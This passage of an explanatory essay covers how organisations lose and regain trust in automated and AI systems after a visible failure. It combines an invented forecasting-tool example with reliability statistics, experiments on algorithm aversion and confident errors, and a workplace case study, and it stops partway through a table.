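# Trust in automated systems after a visible failure: what it costs organisations and how it returns

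## Trust, reliance and the time a failure costs

Organisations hand many routine judgements to automated systems: how much stock to order, which payments to query, when to service a machine. Engineers and psychologists have argued since the 1970s that trust governs how people use such systems, and many of their studies concern an operator at the controls. In an organisation, people who never touch the system also decide whether it may run. When it fails in front of them, engineers may need only days to fix the fault, while the organisation takes months to resume using the system as before.

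In an invented example, a wholesaler of garden supplies uses a tool that forecasts demand for each product and places the orders. It makes 100 forecasts a day and has made 3,000 without a serious error. At a board meeting one Monday in March, the finance director presents its forecast that compost sales will rise twelvefold by May, with a stated confidence of 97%. Another director points out that the warehouse could not hold that much compost. The supplier had begun to count single bags instead of packs of twelve, and the tool had counted each bag as a pack. Engineers fix the problem by Friday. The board still withdraws the tool's permission to place orders and tells two analysts to check every forecast before anyone uses it, which cuts the number of forecasts from 100 a day to ten. The board restores the permission in December.

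The compost forecast was a *visible failure*, meaning an error that people who decide on a system's use, or who depend on it, see or read about. It was also a *confident error*, a wrong output or action given with no sign of doubt or with high stated confidence. The *repair time*, from the failure to a working technical fix, was four days, while the *recovery time*, from the failure until reliance or autonomy returned to earlier levels, was nine months. For those nine months the wholesaler carried an *oversight burden*, which is the reviews, approvals, tests and reports that an organisation adds after a failure, and the labour and delay they cause. If the board had also shelved a staff-rota program from another supplier, that would have been *spillover*, the effect of one system's failure on trust in a different system.

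*Trust* is a person's belief that a system will perform as needed when its errors could affect them. *Reliance* is what people do with the system: how often they use it, accept its output or let it act unchecked. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on operators and their machines, Lee and See describe trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They list factors that can make reliance differ from trust, such as workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own skill. Usage logs are therefore a poor measure of trust. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. In companies the opposite often happens, as when a buyer still uses a tool she distrusts because nobody kept the old spreadsheet.

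*Executive trust* is the willingness of those who control budgets and permissions to let a system operate. It involves more than belief in the system. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) makes this distinction by separating "trusting beliefs" from "trusting intentions". A director may think the forecasting tool is sound and still vote against it because she would have to answer for the next mistake.

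### Why some distrust should outlast a repair

The tool worked again by Friday, but the board had reason to keep waiting. The repair had removed one known fault, and the board needed to know how often the remaining faults would make the tool fail. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause trouble on average once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

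The compost fault could support either reading. It surfaced within a few thousand runs, so it was probably one of the more frequent faults, and the tool is better without it. It also got past everyone who had tested the tool, so other faults may have too. Only more running can settle the matter, and until then some of the board's caution is *warranted distrust*, meaning distrust that the available evidence about the repaired system still justifies. Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of what the system can really do, so in their usage distrust is always a mistake. But after a repair nobody knows what the system can really do, so the board can be right to doubt the tool even if it is flawless from Friday on.

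### How many clean runs it takes

The size of the warranted part follows from a short calculation. Suppose each run fails with a small probability p. Over n runs the expected number of failures is λ = np, and the Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare and unconnected events, gives the probability of exactly k failures:

P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which a record at least as good as the observed one would turn up only 5% of the time. With no failures in n runs, the bound solves P(0) = e^(−λ) = 0.05, where λ = np is the expected number of failures at rate p. This gives λ = ln 20 ≈ 3.00, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the formula, for n above 30, to doctors who read of complication rates of zero or have not yet had a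 disaster themselves. A surgeon with 100 operations and no disaster cannot, on that record alone, exclude a rate of 3%.

With one failure in n runs, a record "as good or better" means either no failures or one, so the equation becomes P(0) + P(1) = e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05. Solving it by trial and error gives λ ≈ 4.74, so the bound is p ≈ 4.74/n.

The forecasting tool had 3,000 clean runs before the board meeting, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate was 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The failed compost forecast raised that bound to about 0.16%. If the old record still counts, the tool needs about 1,744 more clean runs, or 4,744 runs in total, to get back to 0.1%. If the repaired version counts as a new system, it needs 3,000 clean runs.

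| Clean runs still needed | At 100 runs a day | At 10 runs a day | If use stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,744 (old record counts) | about 17 days | about 174 days | never |
| 3,000 (repaired version counts as new) | 30 days | 300 days | never |

The invented board waited about 270 days, during which the analysts let through roughly 2,700 forecasts. By the stricter count, this wait was about right. At the old pace of 100 forecasts a day, the same evidence would have been available by the middle of April. Most of the recovery time in this example comes from the checking, which delayed the evidence that would have made it unnecessary.

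After a failure, a tool with a longer clean record also needs more clean runs to regain its earlier bound. The extra runs always come to about 58% of the clean record, so a tool with 300 clean runs would need only 174 more to regain its (much weaker) bound of 1%. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask how many more miles without a death a self-driving car would need to restore the earlier claim after a fatal accident that its maker attributes to bad luck. In their method, unlike the simple bound, the number of extra miles levels off for very long records, at one divided by the failure rate the engineers had aimed for. With the goal in their example, a hundred times safer than human drivers, that is still about 9 billion miles.

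A 95% bound of 0.1% means, as Zhao and colleagues explain, that a system with a worse failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing so clean a record. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%. Calculating that chance also requires a stated belief about the failure rate before the test, and this belief can make a large difference. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars kill no more often per mile than human drivers did in 2013, the simple bound requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer needs 69 million, even when the method uses the least favourable assumptions compatible with that belief. One who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Two directors who start with different beliefs may therefore disagree about the same forecasting record while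 both reasoning properly.

The bound is also a poor basis for a budget. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that upper bounds chosen for caution can backfire when people use them in later decisions. An organisation that treats 0.1% as the actual failure rate would plan for three failures in the next 3,000 runs. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely, and then saw 3,000 runs without a failure, would expect about one.

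### Whether the old record still counts

The choice between 1,744 and 3,000 runs depends on a judgement about how much the repair changed the program. If the engineers changed one line that converts pack sizes, most of the old record still applies, but if they retrained the whole model, the record describes a different program. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that assessors often either reuse old evidence in full, which invites overconfidence, or discard it, which wastes evidence that was costly to collect. They propose that assessors state how confident they are that the new situation is no worse than the old one, and weight the old record accordingly. In their worked example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer traffic, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 summer ones.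 That ratio should not be applied to a repair, because the software in the example stays the same.

Zhao and colleagues worked through an example in which version B of a driving system replaces version A. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a failure, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further testing. If she is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million miles of its own, and if she is 80% confident, about 170 million. That last figure is more than twice what A needed, because A began with 90% confidence in its design, while B has only 80% assurance that it is no worse. Version A never failed in this example, so a tool that has failed is in an even weaker position. Even so, a small doubt about whether the repair broke something else can add more testing time than the failure itself, and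 a board would do well to ask about it.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculations assume that runs are independent, that the failure rate is constant, and that someone notices every failure. The wholesaler's tool fits none of these assumptions well. A hundred forecasts made on one morning use the same supplier files, so one wrong pack size spoils many of them, and a hundred correct forecasts from that morning are weaker evidence of reliability than a hundred independent successes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats it as an open question whether assuming independence makes a system look more reliable than it is, though it is natural to suspect that it does. Results from a quiet November are also weak evidence of how often the tool will fail in the spring rush. If nobody compares a wrong forecast with actual sales, it is recorded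 as a success.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make each of these problems worse. Zhao points out that earlier replies in a conversation shape later ones, so 2,000 responses may carry far less information than 2,000 independent trials. Zhao also cites an experiment in which models trained to follow instructions gave more plausible wrong answers, and participants overlooked some of them. The service can also change, because its behaviour depends on the model, the standing instructions, the documents it retrieves and the filters around it. Researchers found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. A company that rents such a model may find its count of clean runs out of date even though nobody in the company has changed anything.

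Concealment damages trust more than any of this. Suppose customers learned that the maker of the forecasting tool had seen the pack-size fault at another customer in January and kept quiet. They would stop seeing the compost forecast as a *competence failure*, caused by lack of ability, and start seeing it as an *integrity failure*, caused by dishonesty or concealment by those responsible. Kim and colleagues explain why people judge the two differently. Most of us assume that an able person sometimes performs badly, so we infer little from one bad performance. We also assume that an honest person does not cheat even when they could gain from it, so we infer a lot from one dishonest act. For example, we still think of a batter who once hit a home run as a home-run hitter after he strikes out, and we keep thinking of a clerk who embezzled once as an embezzler.

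That asymmetry was found in how people judge other people, but it also makes sense in the wholesaler's case. A competence failure adds one to the number of failures. An integrity failure casts doubt on all 3,000 clean runs, because a supplier who hid one fault may have hidden others, so the count goes back to zero however small the original error was. The dishonesty is always a person's, since automation, as Lee and See note, has no intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers.

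How to answer such a charge is less clear. In the two experiments by Kim and colleagues, an apology repaired trust better than a denial after an alleged lapse of competence, but a denial worked better after an alleged lapse of integrity. Gillespie and Dietz, who write about employees' trust in their employer in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, doubt that such results apply to organisations. The experiments mostly involve one offender, one victim and a single verbal reply given in private, whereas an organisation's failure has many contributors, is often public and calls for a long series of measures. Denial is also risky for a company because a regulator can inspect its records.

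### The hot stove effect

Every figure in the table depends on the runs continuing, but a bad experience makes people stop. Someone who has burnt a hand on a stove keeps away from stoves and never finds out that most of them are cold. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect and argued that it explains much of what looks like timidity in organisations. Their explanation doesn't rely on people's character or the firm's culture, which usually get the blame. People who repeat what went well and drop what went badly will become biased against options that at first looked worse than they were, especially risky and new ones.

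Suppose a hundred companies each install the same tool, which fails on average once in 1,000 runs, and each abandons it at the first failure. About ten of them will see that failure within the first 100 runs. Their observed failure rate will be at least ten times the true one, and because they have stopped using the tool, they will never correct it. About five companies will see 3,000 runs without a failure and overrate the tool, but they will keep using it, and later failures will eventually correct their estimate. None of the companies has reasoned badly from what it saw. Denrell argues in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias arises because only overestimates get corrected. He extends the argument to people who merely use the suspect option less. They still learn, but from a smaller sample, so the bias persists.

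Lee and See describe the same loop among machine operators, who don't use a system they distrust and so get little reason to trust it. How far trust falls after an error, and how much of it returns, are questions for experiments. The evidence for executives is less direct. *Hot Stove Effect*, a short web account of the theory, cites a 2016 study by the finance researchers Dittmar and Duchin, who found that managers who had experienced a bankruptcy or another financial shock earlier in their careers held less debt and invested less. This fits the theory but does not show that the managers were too cautious, since they may have learned something true. According to the same account, it usually takes other people to end the avoidance, such as a boss who tells an employee to try again. A board has no such boss, which is one reason to expect avoidance to last longer at the top of an organisation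 than further down.

On the Friday of the repair, warranted distrust and the hot stove effect look identical, because in both cases the board doubts the tool and the evidence supports that doubt. Afterwards, warranted distrust shrinks with every clean run, and a board that holds it will want those runs to happen. Under the hot stove effect, the board stops running the tool, so its distrust is unchanged years later. That board can truthfully say that no new evidence contradicts its distrust, which therefore remains technically warranted. But it still has to defend its decision not to gather evidence, and that defence depends on what the board would have to give up to gather it.

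The wholesaler could easily have tested its forecasting tool without relying on it, by letting it make all 100 forecasts a day, acting only on the ten that the analysts had approved, and comparing the rest with sales when the figures came in. But Lee and See point out that while operators can watch a system that supplies information without relying on it, they can observe an automatic pump controller only while it controls the pump. With systems like the controller, someone has to decide how much risk to accept before the evidence exists. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this is done in aviation. Nobody can show before certification that an aircraft type will fly its whole life without a software failure. It is enough to be confident about the first six months and the few aircraft that will fly in them, and those months then supply the evidence for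 the next period and a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports a formal version of this approach for self-driving cars, in which staged deployment limits the early risk while safe driving steadily strengthens the prediction of future safety.

Permanently abandoning a system is sometimes still the right choice, for instance when a failure could kill someone and a decent alternative is available. Denrell and March concede this. An organisation that learns more slowly, or forgets more readily, will give more good systems a second chance, but it will also keep bad systems longer.

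## Experiments on trust after an AI error

A company that loses trust in a forecasting tool after an error cannot know what it would have done if nobody had noticed the error. Psychologists can approximate that comparison by giving the same system to hundreds of people and letting only some of them see its mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies that did this. The title refers to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. The paper uses "algorithm" to mean any statistical model or fixed rule that turns evidence into a forecast.

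### Forecasters who saw the model err

In the first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read the files of real past applicants, with test scores, interview ratings and other details, and predicted each one's percentile rank in the class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same details. The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw after each how well the student had done. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third did both, and the last had no practice. Everyone then made a single choice between using their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, and earned a dollar for each chosen forecast within five percentiles of the true rank.

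The model would have earned the average participant $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, and the same happened in the three other studies that varied what participants saw. Across all five studies, 83% of those who watched both forecasters saw the model beat the human. Even they chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

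Seeing the model perform made people less likely to bet on it, but the size of the effect depended on the task. In two of the studies, online participants ranked US states by their number of departing air passengers, and the human forecasts were off by nearly twice as much as the model's. In the larger study, with 1,036 people, Dietvorst and colleagues separately analysed participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a forecast exactly right. Of these, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. Seeing the model perform had about three times as strong an effect in the first admissions study as in the air passenger studies, based on correlations calculated from the published test statistics.

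Seeing errors lowered confidence in the model more consistently than confidence in human forecasters. Confidence in the model fell in all four studies, in the first from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. The human's errors were larger, but seeing them lowered confidence in the human in only one study, where the human was a stranger rather than the participant. Participants' pride in their own forecasts cannot be the whole explanation, because in that study people who had seen the model err turned away from it even though the alternative was someone else's forecasts.

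Part of the lost confidence corrected an overestimate. Participants in the airline experiment who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it managed six. Those who had seen it perform expected about 15, which was still far too many but much closer. Their lower opinion of the model was therefore reasonable, but their decision to bet on a worse human forecaster was harder to justify. Most people who felt equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform.

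The participants in these five studies watched a sophisticated model make a run of ordinary errors and learned that it was imperfect. A visible failure in a company, like the compost forecast, is usually a single, much larger error by a system that people have already used for some time. The participants also chose only once, within the hour, so the studies measure how far reliance falls but not how long it takes to return.

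### When people forgive a model

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that the 2015 paper does not show that people dislike algorithms in general, although many researchers have cited it as proof that they do. When they repeated the airline task without showing anyone how the model had performed, 66% of participants chose the model over their own forecast and 88% chose it over another participant's. People start out willing to rely on a model, so their reliance can fall substantially after an error.

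The size of the error also matters. In the experiments of *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, participants learned of a previous error by an AI forecaster, a human forecaster or both. When the two had made the same error, people did not abandon the AI. They turned from it when its error was larger than they would have expected from a human, but not when it was merely larger than they had expected from the AI. On this account, people compare the two forecasters and update sensibly, which weakens the case for a special prejudice against machines. It also suggests why the compost forecast did so much harm, since no human buyer would have ordered twelve times the usual amount.

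*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) summarises experiments by Berger and colleagues in which people who received bad advice reduced their reliance on an algorithm more than on a human, unless the algorithm could learn. This fits the belief, expressed by participants in the 2015 studies, that humans are better than models at learning from mistakes.

Continued contact with an AI can even raise trust, despite its errors. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made a first guess, saw an AI's prediction and could then revise their guess. Overall, those who learned the true outcome after each couple moved further towards the AI's advice than those who were never told. But when participants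 had followed the AI and its prediction proved worse than their own first guess, they trusted it less on later couples and often went against its advice.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), a follow-up by the original team, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The researchers told participants how large the model's average error was. Among 288 laboratory participants predicting school pupils' test results, only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could change each one by up to ten percentiles. In a later study, the amount of control made little difference, as 71% chose the model when they could move its forecasts by ten percentiles and 68% when they could move them by only two, compared with 47% when they could not change them.

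Being able to adjust the model's forecasts also softened people's reaction to errors. In another study, 818 people made ten forecasts with the model, saw how far off they had been, and chose a method for ten more. Those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged became less satisfied and less confident once they saw the results. Those who could adjust them did not, though they had done slightly worse. For the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts left the task entirely to the model, compared with 12% of the others.

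Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, replicated the main result with 280 people and a different task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. Being able to change the forecasts again made people more willing to use the model. Some participants also saw graphs of how each factor entered the forecast, but the effect was small and not statistically significant in a sample of this size. Ahn and colleagues likewise found no reliable gain in trust from explanations of how their AI reached its predictions. After a failure, letting users change a model's output may therefore help a supplier more than explaining how the model works.

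### Five confident errors in seven minutes

The experiments described so far gave people forecasts without showing how confident the model was. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) focused on stated confidence, using a betting game of 60 questions with a simulated AI system. On each question, the player saw the system's answer and its confidence as a percentage, judged whether the answer was right, and bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement. The game then revealed whether the answer was right and paid out or deducted the stake. The questions had invented premises, so players could not know the answers or look them up.

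On ordinary questions, the system was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% for right answers and between 20% and 55% for wrong ones, which made it a good guide to whether an answer was correct. A control group saw only ordinary questions. For a second group, the system answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly, each with at least 70% confidence, and the remaining 45 questions were ordinary again.

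Players who saw the AI make confident errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89% in the control group, and after question 15 they earned 4.0 cents per question rather than 5.2. A third group instead saw five right answers given with very low confidence. These players earned 4.2 cents per question, but their bets fell less than those of the players who saw confident errors, so mainly the confident errors made people wary.

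Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. The second column of the table compares each player's bets before and after the errors. The earnings are counted from question 19, when the errors were over for every group, so they differ slightly from the figures above.

| Confident errors | Change in bet (cents) | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earned per question (cents) |
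|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 92% | 5.3 |
| 1 | −0.5 (not significant) | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% | 4.8 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% | 5.0 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% | 3.7 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% | 2.9 |

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets (p = 0.24; chance alone would produce a change at least this large about a quarter of the time). This is some of the best evidence against the idea that one bad error ruins trust, but it is weaker than it looks. The project's roughly 18,000 responses, or some 300 sessions of 60 questions, were spread over many conditions, so a small effect could easily go undetected. Bets and earnings both fell in this condition.

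Bets stopped falling after five errors, but earnings kept falling. A bet of b cents on a judgement that is right with probability p earns b(2p − 1) cents on average, so players can earn less by betting less or by judging worse. Most of the lost earnings came from smaller bets when there were five errors, and from misjudging which answers to believe when there were nine.

By the last twenty questions, the players who had seen five errors had relearned how to judge the system. They judged 90% of the answers correctly, almost as many as the control group, but they still bet 5.3 cents against the control group's 6.8. The hot stove effect cannot explain the smaller bets, because these players, unlike a cautious board, learned the truth after every question, whatever they had staked.

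By question 15, a typical player in the five-error group had seen about eight answers with a confidence of 70% or more, and five of them were false. By question 60, the player had seen about 19, still with five false. Someone who gave every question equal weight would therefore expect a highly confident answer to be wrong about a quarter of the time, which is a good reason to be less sure than the control group. It is a poor reason to bet less, because gains and losses were equal. Anyone who wanted the most money on average should have staked the full 10 cents on every judgement that was more likely right than wrong, but neither group did.

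The game offers limited evidence about recovery. Nobody told the players that the system had been repaired, so they had to infer from its answers alone that it had improved. A board that has read the engineers' report has other evidence. The average session also lasted only 6.7 minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues use "long-term" to mean the rest of the session, and they suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken these effects. The bets measure how well players think they can tell the system's good answers from its bad ones, which is not quite the same as trust in the system, since a player can stake 10 cents on an answer being wrong.

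### Errors that users miss

A confident error may not damage trust if users don't learn the truth. Players of the betting game learned it within seconds, but most users of AI tools don't. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to name the city in a photograph with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. For one group of 42 people, the AI stated an average confidence of 80%, and only 11 of them noticed that it was overconfident. The group as a whole trusted the AI as much as another group trusted a version with accurate confidence, and followed more bad advice than that group did.

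In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI was overconfident and showed them after each practice photograph whether it had been right. This time, 31 of 42 recognised the overconfidence. They followed bad advice less often but also rejected good advice more often, and the human and AI together did no better. Participants also trusted the AI's accuracy less than in the first experiment (4.4 against 5.2), although its accuracy was 70% both times.

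*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when participants got no feedback, an assistant that was always wrong kept persuading them in 48% of cases, compared with 38% for one that was always right. In one of its experiments, participants trusted language models more than human advisers (83% to 65%), and a good track record helped the models more than the humans. These results are hard to reconcile with a general aversion to algorithms, but they fit reasonably well with the older studies, in which people turned away only after they had seen the errors.

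Seeing AI errors does not affect everyone's trust equally. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey of language model users on how false but plausible answers had affected their trust. About half (49%) said it had not changed, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group had not known that such errors happened until the survey showed them an example, while others had known for a long time and described a slow decline. Self-reports are weak evidence here, since people remember their past trust imperfectly and anyone who had given up on the tools was less likely to take part. Still, an average drop in trust can evidently hide one group that barely reacts and another that reacts strongly, so it matters to a company which group its budget holder belongs to.

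Who reveals the error also affects trust. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a social chatbot gave participants wrong information, and then the chatbot itself, a web page or another chatbot presented as an expert corrected it. Participants learned the truth without thinking less of the chatbot only when it corrected itself. They saw the self-correction as a sign of honesty and attributed the error to incomplete information. A correction from the web page or the other chatbot showed them that the first chatbot had been wrong but gave them no reason to expect it to do better next time. Some participants still trusted the chatbot less after a self-correction than they had at the start.

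*When Robots Say No*, a 2025 study, is one of the few experiments that measured how trust recovers. A robot broke participants' trust partway through the session, and the researchers measured trust at several later points. Trust rose again both in the group that received an explanation from the robot and in the group that did not. By the final measurement, the group given an explanation averaged 7.89, nearly its earlier level, while the other averaged 6.21. Explanations had weak results in the forecasting studies, which may be because those explained how a model works in general, while this one came after a specific failure. Each group had only 19 people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

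### From one system to the next

A company with one failed tool usually runs several others, so it matters how far distrust spreads. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the narrowest case, whether it spreads from one subject to another within the same system. They mixed trivia and maths questions and put the confident errors into only one of the two subjects. Bets on that subject fell by 0.94 cents, and bets on the other fell by 0.53 cents, a little over half as much. Players noticed which subject had the errors but also became warier of the other, which was reasonable because both kinds of answer came from the same system.

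In cockpit-style experiments by Keller and Rice (2010), participants used several automated aids at once on the same control panel, and one faulty aid lowered their trust in the others. This is full spillover from one device to another, though people may well see aids on one panel as parts of a single machine.

In 13 studies with 3,724 participants, Longoni and colleagues tested whether a failure in one US state would affect what people expect of a different system in another. In Study 1a, 205 people read a news story, based on a real case, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care had been cut from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Study 1b used a story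 about miscalculated British welfare payments, with 300 participants chosen to resemble the US population. Study 1c used a story about a false accusation of benefit fraud in Michigan, with 202 participants who all had a background in computing or high technology.

| Study | Rating after an algorithm's failure | Rating after a person's failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, general online sample | 5.32 | 4.84 |
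| 1b, representative US sample | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| 1c, technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 |

The gap was about half a point each time, and the technology workers showed it as clearly as everyone else. Longoni and colleagues call the effect *algorithmic transference*, meaning that people generalise from one algorithm to another more readily than from one person to another. The effect is reliable but modest. A randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the human story about 60% of the time.

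Every participant in these three studies read about a failure, so the ratings cannot show how much the story changed anyone's mind. People may already expect algorithms to miscalculate benefits more often than clerks do. Later studies tried to address this by telling all participants that between 35% and 40% of such calculations are wrong, and the gap in ratings between algorithms and clerks remained.

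The researchers' explanation is that people see algorithms as all alike. In Study 2, some of the 502 participants rated how similar the algorithms doing such work in different agencies were to one another, and the others rated the people doing it. The algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 for similarity and the people 4.46. Statistically, this perceived similarity accounted for most of the difference in the ratings. Participants who scored high on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised as much as those who scored low.

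If similarity is the cause, stressing differences should remove the effect. In Study 3, some of the 403 participants also read that different states use different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. This information lowered the second algorithm's rating from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 that participants gave a person. It would not have changed a general dislike of algorithms, so the result supports the similarity explanation. The test was rather blunt, though, because participants were practically told not to generalise.

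Whether the reassurance is true depends on what the two tools share. If they come from unrelated suppliers, they may share very little, in which case distrust of the second has no basis. But if both run on the same rented language model, they may share the fault that caused the failure, and then a board is right to worry about both. The wholesaler in the invented example could have asked its rota supplier whether the rota program read any of the files that had misled the forecasting tool.

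Human oversight also removed the effect. In Study 5, participants who had read about an algorithm's failure rated a second algorithm 5.39, but only 4.30 if it prepared a calculation and a person made the final decision. Participants who had read about a person's failure rated a second person 4.60. This may help to explain why organisations add human review after a failure, even for systems that have not failed. But participants rated only a description, without seeing whether the reviewer caught any errors or having to pay for the review.

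Spillover also changed what people said they would do. In Study 6b, 201 parents and expectant parents read about wrong calculations of family benefits in Michigan. Some read that an algorithm had made the errors and were asked about applying for the same benefit in their own state if it used an algorithm. Others read that a person had made them and were asked about applying if their state used a person. The first group was less willing to apply. In one of the smaller studies, participants were more inclined to expect the same failure from another algorithm after an algorithm miscalculated benefits (5.14) than from another brand after a named brand did (4.21). They assumed that people were behind the brand's decisions. A headline with "AI" in it may therefore harm other companies more than one that names the supplier.

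### From paid participants to executives

None of the participants in these experiments ran an organisation. Those in the 2015 laboratory studies were in their early twenties on average, and most of those who read about failed benefit systems were paid 35 cents to do so online. They made immediate decisions for themselves, with a few dollars at stake and nobody to answer to. Executives make decisions that affect other people, usually in a group and over months, and they can consult engineers.

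Logg and colleagues come closest to a comparison. They recruited 70 professionals who worked on national security, mostly for the US government, and 301 online participants. Both groups made four estimates, including how likely Tesla was to deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 and how likely Britain was to trigger its exit from the European Union by July 2017. They then saw advice and could revise their estimates. Everyone got the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice, from 0% for ignoring it to 100% for adopting it.

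The online participants changed their forecasts more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and as a result their forecasts were less accurate than those of the lay participants when the advice was algorithmic. This suggests that experienced people may rely less on a system before it has made any mistake. No participant saw an error, so we can't tell from this experiment how experienced people react to one. They might lose less trust because they had less to begin with, or they might take the error as proof that they had been right all along. The two groups also differed in more than experience, since all but three of the professionals were men and they were several years older on average.

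Some of the laboratory findings should carry over better than others. Technical training made no difference to algorithmic transference, so there is no obvious reason why a chief technology officer would be immune. The findings on people who chose between a model's forecasts and their own carry over less well, since directors seldom make the forecasts that a tool would replace. Directors are more like the participants who chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Those participants bet on the model more often overall than people who could bet on their own forecasts, but they too were less likely to choose it after seeing it err.

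The laboratory and the warehouse differ most when people adjust a model's forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues recommend letting people change forecasts by a small, fixed amount, which makes them more willing to use the model and limits how much they can worsen its forecasts. But they also cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments reduced forecasting errors because the experts knew things the model did not. Their small adjustments were unnecessary. A limit of a few percent would have made the wholesaler's directors more comfortable with their tool, but the order for twelve times the usual amount of compost would have gone through almost unchanged.

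## A company's AI tool and its relaunch

Most of the experiments on trust after an error lasted less than an hour, but a company can lose trust in a system over years. Vuori, Burkhard and Pitkäranta (2026), in *It's Amazing*, followed one such case at a Scandinavian software consultancy of 600 to 650 people, which they call TechCo. In 2018 the company gave its staff an AI tool that they disliked. Use rose after a revamped version came out in 2019 but then fell, and TechCo had discontinued the tool by 2021.

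TechCo began in 2000 with five employees. Even when it had several hundred, they relied on their own contacts to find out who knew what, as INSEAD's *Beyond Algorithms* (2026), a business school case about the company, recounts. The tool was an attempt to automate this. An algorithm processed each employee's "digital footprint", which included calendar entries, search keywords and messages on internal channels such as Slack but not social media accounts, and produced a map of who had which skills. Someone stuck on a piece of software could look up a colleague to ask, and managers could use the map to choose teams for client projects. The staff were also trying out a future product, since TechCo hoped to sell the software to its customers, according to Aalto University's *Why are 80 percent of companies failing to benefit from AI?*

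The researchers tracked the tool for more than a year, according to *Unlock AI's Full Potential* in the Journal of Management Studies. They interviewed managers and employees, and they also had the development team's own interviews with staff and the company's usage statistics. The statistics could show that use was falling, and people gave their reasons in the interviews. Interviews are a much weaker guide to how many of the 600 felt the same way.

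### Four combinations of trust

Vuori and colleagues distinguish *cognitive trust*, the belief that a tool performs well, from *emotional trust*, the feeling of being comfortable with it. Employees could have both, either one or neither, and those with each combination treated their own data differently.

| Combination | Thought the tool worked well | Felt comfortable with it | What they did with their data |
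|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust | Yes | Yes | Carried on as before |
| Uncomfortable trust | Yes | No | Marked calendar events as private or described them vaguely |
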